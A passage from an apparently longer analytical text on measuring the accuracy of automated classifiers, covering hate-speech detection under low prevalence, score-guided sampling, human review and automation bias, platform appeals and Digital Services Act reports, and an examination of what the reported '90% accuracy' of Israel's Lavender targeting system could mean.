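A random sample of real posts avoids that assumption. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, excluding retweets. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three raters followed detailed guidelines to label each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was kept.

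On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

All three raters agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but the label is so rare that they could have reached that figure even if they had disagreed about every one of the roughly 1,700 hateful tweets.

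Tonneau and colleagues scored systems by average precision, which doesn't require a threshold. It is calculated by going through the posts from highest score to lowest, noting at each hateful post the share of posts so far that were hateful, and averaging those shares. If the only three hateful posts come 1st, 3rd and 6th, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and average precision is 72%. If harmless posts became ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, the hateful ones would come 1st, 12th and 33rd, and average precision would fall to 42%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the same distributions of scores produce an average precision of 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are.

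Across the systems, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's functional tests, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Part of the drop occurs because hate speech is rarer in HateDay. A system that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of hate speech, which is more than 50% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The 9.4% is therefore about 13 times better than chance, but it is far too low for automatic removal. The best system did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any language or country.

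Some false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, presumably because they share swear words with hate speech. Other false alarms quoted hateful remarks, or were replies that might have been hateful but made little sense without the conversation. Among the hateful tweets that systems missed, attacks on political groups and on women or men were over-represented in most samples, as were tweets on which the raters had disagreed.

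Across the European languages, the best system for each language had an average precision of 23.1% on average, compared with 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English, which is included in the European figure, scored only 10.1%, although it had the most training data. Tonneau and colleagues found that systems did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of training data made no significant difference. With only 12 samples, this is suggestive at best. The scores are also hard to compare because average precision rises with prevalence, and hateful tweets were about four times as common in the Indian sample as in the English one.

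### Whether newer language models have fixed this

That study tested two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by much of the same team, added OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets from the same day, two thirds of them drawn at random. Its raters applied Twitter's policy, which doesn't protect political groups, and hate speech averaged 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages. In German it was 0.25%, down from 1.0% in the first study, probably because about two thirds of the hate in the original German sample had political targets.

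GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The other systems did not solve this problem, as the best average precision among them ranged from 2% (Turkish) to 31% (French).

The test may have been somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1. The model answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't adjust a threshold. It was also instructed to count subtle negativity towards a group and to treat traits such as age and disability as protected, while the raters used a narrower definition. Some of its false alarms may have been correct under its instructions.

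Scores above 95% on HateCheck, like those of Wang and Song's four models, don't show whether newer models do better when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a system with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 5%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.28% of harmless tweets, or one in 360. HateCheck has fewer than 2,000 harmless cases, too few to measure such a low rate reliably.

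A system with poor precision can still be good at ranking. In the larger study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, although only about one in 22 of those would have been hateful. Using the best systems from the first study, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English-language tweets, 10% is 5.1 million a day.

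### Building a sample at a reasonable cost

The margin of error on recall depends on how many hateful posts the sample contains, however many harmless ones surround them.

| Hateful posts in sample | Margin of error if recall is 70% | Random posts needed at 0.7% prevalence | Random posts needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 points | 4,300 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 9 points | 14,300 | 100,000 |
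| 400 | 4.5 points | 57,000 | 400,000 |

HateDay's Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and Perspective's average precision there was 9.1%, give or take 6.1 points. A hundred hateful posts is a sensible minimum for a single overall figure, and comparing two systems or two groups usually takes several hundred.

Precision also depends on the false positive rate, so the tester needs many harmless posts to estimate that rate well. As Brabec and colleagues note, a false positive rate of 0.1% measured on 10,000 harmless posts is based on only ten mistakes. The real rate could, by chance, be between 0.05% and 0.18%. With 90% recall and 0.1% prevalence, precision could then be as low as 33% or as high as 65%. Brabec and colleagues therefore advise against discarding posts to make a test set's prevalence match the platform's. It is better to keep every labelled post and calculate precision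 with the formula.

Testers can label fewer posts if they use the system's scores to choose which ones to label. Suppose that 7,000 of a platform's million posts are hateful, and that the system flags 50,000 posts, including 5,000 of the hateful ones. A random sample of 4,000 posts would contain about 28 hateful posts. If the tester instead draws 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged posts, the sample will contain about 200 hateful posts that the system flagged and about four that it missed.

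The tester then has to weight the results. Each flagged post in the sample represents 25 posts (50,000/2,000) and each unflagged one represents 475 (950,000/2,000), so the estimated number of hateful posts is 200 × 25 + 4 × 475, or 6,900. Without the weights, the tester would conclude that 5% of all posts were hateful.

This design reduces the margin of error on precision from about 4 points to just over 1. Recall remains very uncertain because it depends on the four hateful posts that the system missed. If the tester had happened to find two instead of four, estimated recall would be 84% instead of 72%.

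Dividing the scores into more bands can make the estimates less variable. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 cases from each tenth of the score distribution, rather than sampling at random, reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and of precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) reports that more elaborate score-guided methods settled on the right F1 score faster than random sampling for five of six datasets.

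Pinterest samples in this way every day, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of it. Compared with sampling by views alone, the method made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise, because a few low-scoring items then carry very large weights. In a simulation, the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide under the most extreme setting as under the one Pinterest uses.

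Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating items, which can differ greatly from the share of items that are violating. In the Twitter data, two thirds of hateful tweets attracted no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% attracted four fifths of the engagement with hateful tweets. A system that missed only the popular hateful tweets could have high recall by tweets and low recall by views, so anyone claiming a recall figure has to specify which measure they used.

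### Other places and other days

Even a random sample describes only one population at one time. In the larger Twitter study, 0.60% of French tweets and 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful. A system with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate in both languages would have a precision of about 10% in French and 2% in Portuguese. Error rates also vary. On Nigerian tweets, a classifier built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, though HateDay's guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier.

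Each Twitter study covers a single day. If a terrorist attack or an election raised prevalence from 0.7% to 2.8%, the precision of the system in the first example would rise from 11% to 34% even though the system had not improved. A company that compares precision between quarters should therefore recalculate it at a fixed prevalence and publish the result beside the actual figure. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) calls the recalculated figure "normalized precision".

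More labels won't always make a trend clearer. Dobi and colleagues found that, for many policies, topic changes and inconsistent labelling cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. When measured prevalence suddenly rises, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

### When a few disputed labels decide the result

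At the high threshold in the earlier example, the system flags 169 of the 20,000 posts, 70 of them correctly, so its precision is 41%. If an appeals panel reviewed the 99 false alarms and decided that 20 were hateful after all, precision would rise to 53%. If the panel instead decided that 20 of the 70 correct flags were offensive but not hateful, precision would fall to 30%. In both cases the panel would change one label in a thousand, and accuracy would stay above 99%.

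Real labels are at least this fragile. In part of the larger Twitter study, raters also marked scams among 80,000 tweets, with raw agreement above 97%. But the number of scams was 955 if one rater's vote was enough, 148 if it took two and 34 if it took all three. Raters also disagreed about hate speech. Of 423 hateful tweets analyzed, all three raters had called only 103 hateful. The first author reviewed every tweet that any rater had marked as hateful, so one person's judgment strongly influenced the labels that determine precision.

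Plain mistakes do similar damage. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items violate a policy and labellers wrongly mark just 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the apparent violations will be false. A standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f),

where f is the labellers' false positive rate and r is their recall. If they catch 90% of violations and measure a prevalence of 0.19%, the formula gives the true value, 0.1%. But if the tester believes that f is 0.05% when it is really 0.1%, the answer is 0.16%.

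Estimating the false positive rate accurately requires many harmless posts whose correct labels are known, and for hate speech there may be no such labels. A tester with three raters can still publish three precision figures, counting a post as hate speech if at least one, at least two or all three raters called it hateful.

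## Testing the people and the system together

The scores discussed so far mostly measure a system working alone. But a flag often goes to a moderator or caseworker, who decides what happens next, so a tester also has to evaluate the final decision.

Suppose a welfare model flags 1,000 files and 600 of the flags are correct. One team of investigators confirms 90% of the correct flags and 50% of the wrong ones, so it pursues 740 applicants, 73% of them correctly. A second team confirms 95% of everything it receives, so it pursues 950 applicants, only 60% of them correctly, which is no better than the model alone. The gap between a team's two confirmation rates (40 points for the first team, zero for the second) shows how well it tells correct flags from wrong ones.

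The second team has automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act names this bias and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes.

### Silent running, random assignment and planted errors

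In silent running, the system scores live cases, but the staff who handle them never see the scores and decide as they did before. The tester learns how many cases the system would flag and where its results differ from staff decisions. Amsterdam's pilot lacked this comparison. Silent running doesn't affect the people whose cases are scored, so it is a sensible first step. It can't show how staff would react to a flag, or whether the system's result or the caseworker's decision is correct when they differ. Someone still has to investigate those cases, ideally without knowing whether the system or the caseworker flagged them.

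The tester can find out how staff react to the system's advice by randomly choosing which cases they review with it and which without it. The two groups should be alike on average, so the tester can attribute any difference beyond chance to the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies this design to a risk score that judges see before trial, and explains how to use the same data to compare people alone, people with the system, and the system alone.

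Such a trial needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. Confirmed fraud is unsuitable because staff find it only in cases they choose to investigate. The trial must also be large. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% requires about 3,200 cases in each group. If the same people handle cases with and without advice, they may apply what they learn from the advice to the cases without it, which hides part of the effect. Assigning whole teams avoids this but requires many teams. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for trials in which staff see advice repeatedly.

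Being watched can change behaviour too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they did so. The researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted to reproduce the same drop in that group.

The third design uses planted cases with known answers, some with wrong advice attached. A randomly chosen group of reviewers should see the same cases without advice. If 30% of reviewers get a case wrong after bad advice but 20% get it wrong unaided, the advice accounts for only 10 percentage points of the error rate. The cases should be old or invented, so that mistakes harm nobody. Planted cases show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often the system gives it. They can also make reviewers more careful than usual, since someone who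 sees several absurd flags in one morning will start checking everything.

A tester who knows how often the system is right can combine the results. Let a be the share of cases on which it is right, G the accuracy that reviewers gain from correct advice, and L the accuracy they lose from wrong advice:

net effect = a × G − (1 − a) × L.

If correct advice raises reviewers' scores by 8 points (G) and wrong advice lowers them by 20 (L), advice helps on average only when the system is right more than 71% of the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, reviewers gain about 5 points. A tester who planted wrong advice in half the cases and reported the raw average would find a loss of 6 points and might reject a useful system.

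### What people do with wrong advice

In a large European Commission study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from either an AI programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. Discrimination is hard for a reviewer to spot because it often shows only as a pattern across hundreds of decisions, and the reviewer sees one applicant at a time.

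People deferred less in other experiments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, so they understate how often people followed incorrect advice when they received it. If most of the advice was correct, people also had more chances to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

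Results are more informative when they are reported separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does this for 122 low-confidence questions, the kind that a system would pass to a person. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. When people were shown the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

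How the system presents its advice also matters. In a fact-checking experiment from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some reviewers saw the evidence an AI had gathered but not its verdict. When the AI was right, these reviewers were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for reviewers without this help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy was no higher with them. A platform could try this by showing moderators the relevant policy clause and the earlier conversation, but not the score.

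The choice of participants may affect a test's results as much as what the participants are shown. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Testers should therefore recruit the staff who will use the system and give them a realistic workload. An expert who catches errors in an unhurried laboratory test may miss them in a 20-second review, the length that +972 Magazine reported for some of Lavender's targets.

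### Trials in which human review helped

Some of the best evidence comes from American child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to pursue. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. For some families, teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

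Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Hospital records are a good outcome measure because an injured child can appear in them whether or not anyone investigated the family, which avoids much of the problem of selective labels. The workers did not follow the score mechanically, and notes from their discussions suggest that it directed their attention to other facts, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because a group with no human decision-maker was legally and practically infeasible.

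*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital admissions because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and calling.

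Neither trial tested whether staff can spot a wrong score. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied this at another child welfare hotline, where a glitch gave call workers misestimated scores. The workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the glitch had distorted the score.

In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who never answered the claim. Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) checked such cases against a list of requirements, with or without an AI assistant. With the assistant, they caught most but not all of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them.

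### Better than what?

A claim that a system reduces errors depends on the alternative. These invented figures show the results of four ways to handle 10,000 welfare applications:

| | Honest applicants accused | Wrongful claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 300 | 200 |
| Present staff with the model | 250 | 180 |
| More staff for the same money | 200 | 150 |
| No screening | 0 | 500 |

A vendor will usually compare the first two rows, which is fair if the office has no other choice. A council setting its budget also needs the third row, because otherwise the model only has to beat an understaffed office. A trial can approximate the third row by giving some reviewers extra time instead of access to the model. The fourth row is a serious option when the sums are small or the office can recover the money later.

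Defenders of automation argue that a system only has to do better than the people who now do the work, because waiting for a perfect one means tolerating more mistakes. This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no official meets. In the default judgment study, people working without help did worse than the AI on every requirement, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

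One objection concerns scale. Classification by machine is cheap, so organisations do more of it. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Shopifreaks (2026). For the previous half-year, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions had proved correct, as Social Media Today reported. At that rate, the system would have made more than 2 million wrongful removals in six months. Human moderators might have a worse error rate and still wrong fewer people, because they could never remove so much. (They would also leave more harmful posts up.)

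Errors may also be correlated. If ten caseworkers each wrongly refuse a different tenth of honest applicants, someone refused by one may succeed with the next. But when ten offices buy the same model, it wrongly refuses the same people at every office, even though the average error rate is unchanged. Having the model check its own work doesn't help if it repeats its first answer. It will still miss 10% of errors, whereas two independent reviewers who each miss 10% will both miss only 1%. Testers should therefore report how often the same people are repeatedly misjudged.

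The remaining objection is that people lose the reasons for a decision and someone to answer for it. To dispute an accusation of fraud, a woman needs to know which statement was allegedly false and to reach someone who can withdraw the accusation. A human signature doesn't guarantee either, because officials can give bad reasons or use procedure to avoid responsibility. The EDPS adds that an organisation shouldn't use the human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A tester can check whether reviewers can explain their decisions from the file, and whether they have the time and authority to overrule the system.

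### What appeals can prove

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal against 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200. It has reversed 40% of the appealed removals and 2% of all removals, but neither figure is the error rate. The 40% covers only removals that users thought worth appealing, and those users probably had stronger cases than most. Using 2% as the error rate would assume that every removal without a successful appeal was correct.

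*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), shows that reversals do set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If all 200 reversals were justified, at least 200 removals were wrong under the platform's own rules, and precision can't exceed 98%. If the platform had promised 99%, it would have missed its target regardless of who chose to appeal, unless at least half of the reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill. This calculation requires that the reversals come from the same 10,000 removals and that the second reviewer applied the same standard to the same evidence.

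Users' reports also put an upper limit on recall. If the platform correctly removed at most 9,800 posts, and later confirmed that 1,000 reported posts it had left up should have been removed, its recall was at most 9,800/10,800, or 91%. A low number of reversals or confirmed reports doesn't show that the platform is accurate, because it can lower both numbers by refusing more appeals and ignoring reports.

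To estimate the error rate, the tester needs a random sample of the 9,500 removals that nobody appealed. If independent reviewers check 200 of them and find 12 mistakes, about 570 of the 9,500 were wrong. Adding the 200 reversals gives an estimated error rate of 7.7% for all 10,000 removals, with a margin of error from about 5% to 12%. This assumes that the platform was right to reject the other 300 appeals, so the reviewers should check some of those too.

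Reversal rates vary widely with who appeals and who decides. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent settlement bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reports a rate of 74% for the year to September 2026 in its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

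The 74% covers only cases in which the centre could see the content. It asked Google for more than 850 items of content and received two. The bodies' rulings aren't ground truth either. Platforms pay the bodies a fee for each dispute, whoever wins, and Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that these fees encourage quantity over quality.

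Counts also depend on how easy it is to complain. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to simplify reporting and appeals (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Complaints could therefore rise in 2027 even if Meta's systems are no less accurate than before.

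### What platforms publish under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, a standard template has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall and explain how they calculated them. Platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

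Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms gave for the second half of 2025:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
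| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its systems missed almost half of the violations, presumably because violations are so rare.

Ranking the platforms by this table would be a mistake, because the columns may not measure the same thing on every platform. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of violating content that it says its systems dealt with "without human review". This suggests TikTok divided automated removals by all the violations it found, in which case violations that nobody found don't count as misses. YouTube's 0.15% is hard to believe as a measure of everything its systems catch, and its figure for ads is 99.96%.

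Only Facebook and Instagram broke down their figures by all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. On 2 December 2026, the Commission and the platforms were still discussing the quality and consistency of the data, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

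Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. A platform could measure it by re-examining a random sample of removals, or by calculating the share of decisions that no appeal had overturned. In the example with 10,000 removals, the second method gives 98%, and would give 99% if the platform granted only 100 appeals instead of 200. The Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders usually have no target to check the reversals against.

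## Assessing a claim to tell fighters from civilians

Unlike platforms in the EU, armies don't have to publish figures for accuracy, precision and recall, so outsiders assessing a targeting system usually have to rely on leaks, official denials and counts of the dead. The most detailed claim so far concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that intelligence staff reportedly found to be 90% accurate. As with hate speech and fraud, a tester has to start by defining the category, which in war is the people an army may lawfully attack.

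### Whom an army may attack

Under the principle of distinction, armies may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Israel and the United States have not joined it, but both accept distinction as customary law.

Soldiers in a regular army are generally lawful targets, even when asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities, and only "for such time" as they do. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance that sets three conditions for direct participation. First, the act must be likely to harm one side militarily, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Second, the harm must follow directly from the act, or from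 an operation that the act is an integral part of. Third, the person must act in support of one side and against the other.

Driving ammunition to a firing position meets these conditions, but driving it from a factory to a port does not. The ICRC holds that assembling bombs in a workshop doesn't meet them either, because the bombs harm nobody until someone plants them. The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt, among others, considers the ICRC's view too narrow.

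The words "for such time" are hard to apply when members of an armed group fight at night and go home in the morning. The ICRC addresses this by asking whether a person has a "continuous combat function". Under this test, people whose lasting role in the group is to fight, or to plan or command the fighting, are lawful targets at any time. Recruiters, financiers and cooks without such a role remain civilians. Critics such as the Canadian military lawyer Kenneth Watkin object that this gives an armed group's cook more protection than a regular army's cook, who is a lawful target. The US Department of Defense uses a wider test, based on whether a person belongs to the group, formally or in practice. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), likewise treats all members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing as lawful targets.

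Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It gives no percentage, and governments disagree about how much doubt is enough. Britain declared that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Until 2023, the American manual on the laws of war stated that customary law contained no such presumption. It now instructs commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the information indicates otherwise.

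A working definition for a targeting system has to specify the person's role, when they held it, and what to do when information is missing. A man who left the military wing last year and a man who joined last week may have similar phone records. If a system has no data on someone, the presumption of civilian status requires it to answer "civilian".

### Where a civilian can end up on the list

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides targeting into stages, each of which can put a civilian at risk. The first is legal qualification, in which people decide which class of person they may attack, such as all members of the military wing. The army then chooses which features to sort people by and a method for sorting them, such as having analysts read files or having software make suggestions to analysts. The next stage, classification,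 is the sorting itself. Finally, identification and location establish that the man in a particular house is the person on the list.

On a conventional battlefield, soldiers usually need to either classify a person or identify them, but not both. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform doesn't need to know the wearer's name. A system like Lavender has to do both, because it classifies people whose location the army doesn't know and must then find them.

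The choice of features matters because the fact that makes someone a lawful target often can't be observed directly. If a drone camera shows a man carrying munitions for an armed group, the footage shows the legal reason for attacking him. Without such direct evidence, the army has to rely on proxies. A uniform is a very good proxy in most wars between states. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests much weaker ones, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses often, which many civilians also do in wartime.

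Several weak proxies can be fairly strong when combined. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 90% of people with all ten suspicious features are members, as are 70% of those with eight. In another, 99% of people who fully fit the profile are real targets, but only half of all real targets fully fit it. Accepting partial fits would identify more targets but also misclassify more civilians as targets.

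Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to "do everything feasible" to verify their targets. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage, because careless identification can undo even the most careful legal analysis. Feasibility depends partly on how much a precaution would hinder the military operation. A delay that halves the errors is more likely to be justified if two in ten targets are wrong than if one in a hundred is. An army can't make that judgment without knowing its error rate, so measuring the rate is first on Wolf's list of precautions to consider when choosing features.

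Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses. Wolf defines it as the share of civilians whom the system marks, but some of the examples use the share of marked people who are civilians. For Lavender, the two differ enormously.

### What the magazine reported and the military denied

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. After they found it 90% accurate, the army let officers act on its lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

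One senior officer, B., described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. also said officers used a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The training labels may have contributed to this. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Civil defence workers rescue people and put out fires, and the laws of war give them special protection. Training on their communications could teach a system to look for people whose phone records resemble those of rescue workers.

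The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024 it said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, The Washington Times reported. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that being in it is never enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must decide separately whether to strike.

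The officers could be telling the truth even if the rules exist, because part of the statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. The two accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine that learns from known militants and ranks other people by how closely they resemble them, with staff setting the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how many suggestions they rejected would help show which account of the reviews is correct.

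The lecture mentioned a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The developer has a list of known members and a much larger population whose status is unknown, with no confirmed civilians to learn from. In the simplest version, the program learns to predict who is on the list and then assumes that

P(on the list | x) = c × P(member | x),

where x is a person's data and c is the share of all members whom the army already knows about. The formula works only if c is the same for every kind of member. B. told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known members were therefore probably more senior or more visible than the people the system was supposed to find.

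Human Rights Watch concludes that the technique relies heavily on guesswork and isn't adequate for identifying lawful targets. It also objects that rating everyone by their resemblance to militants reverses the presumption of civilian status. This objection is strong if officers treat a high rating as sufficient, but much weaker if analysts only use the ratings to decide which files to open first. The training technique alone doesn't show how accurate the model is, but an army could measure the model's errors on people whose status it had established by other means.

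### Three readings of "90 per cent"

The reported check could measure only precision, the share of people identified as fighters who were in fact fighters. If 90% of the 37,000 were classified correctly, 3,700 were not. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the laws of war at West Point, published an analysis with the same interpretation, that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone could put the number of mistakes anywhere from roughly 2,600 to 5,100.

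Even that range assumes that the threshold stayed the same. Suppose the system had marked 20,000 people when staff drew the sample, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 more, of whom only 60% were members. Precision for the whole list would be 76%, with 8,800 people wrongly marked.

Someone who hears only that a system is "90% accurate" could also take it to mean that the system finds 90% of members and wrongly marks 10% of everyone else. In an invented population of one million with 30,000 members, it would mark 27,000 members and 97,000 other people, for a precision of about 22%. The reported sample doesn't support this reading, but a buyer who hasn't seen the test can't rule it out. Rare targets also lower the precision of hate speech filters.

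The same confusion can also make a system sound better than it is. If a system wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, that would be about 0.16% of the population. With the same list, an army could announce that its system correctly passed over 99.8% of civilians.

The third reading depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 says in one place that they measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed civilians. For example, if the 90% were affiliates and a fifth of them were legally civilians, lawful targets would make up 72% (0.9 × 0.8) of those marked.

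| What "90%" means | People marked | Marked people who are not lawful targets | Lawful targets as a share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for lawful targets | 37,000 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Recall, with a 10% false positive rate (invented population) | 124,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| Precision for affiliation, if a fifth of affiliates are civilians | 37,000 | 10,360 | 72% |

Nobody outside the army knows what share of the affiliates are civilians. The share depends partly on whether one accepts the ICRC's test, under which a cook for the military wing is a civilian, or the wider membership test.

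These figures may not include mistakes in identification. B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from militants giving their phones to a son, an older brother or somebody else. If the checkers used the same phone records as the system, the file would still look like a militant's and they would count it as correct. If one phone in ten was in the wrong hands and the check had missed this, the 72% would fall to about 65%. Human Rights Watch says phone location data isn't accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. A second system, which officers called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted them when a marked person came home. According to +972, the army sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't there.

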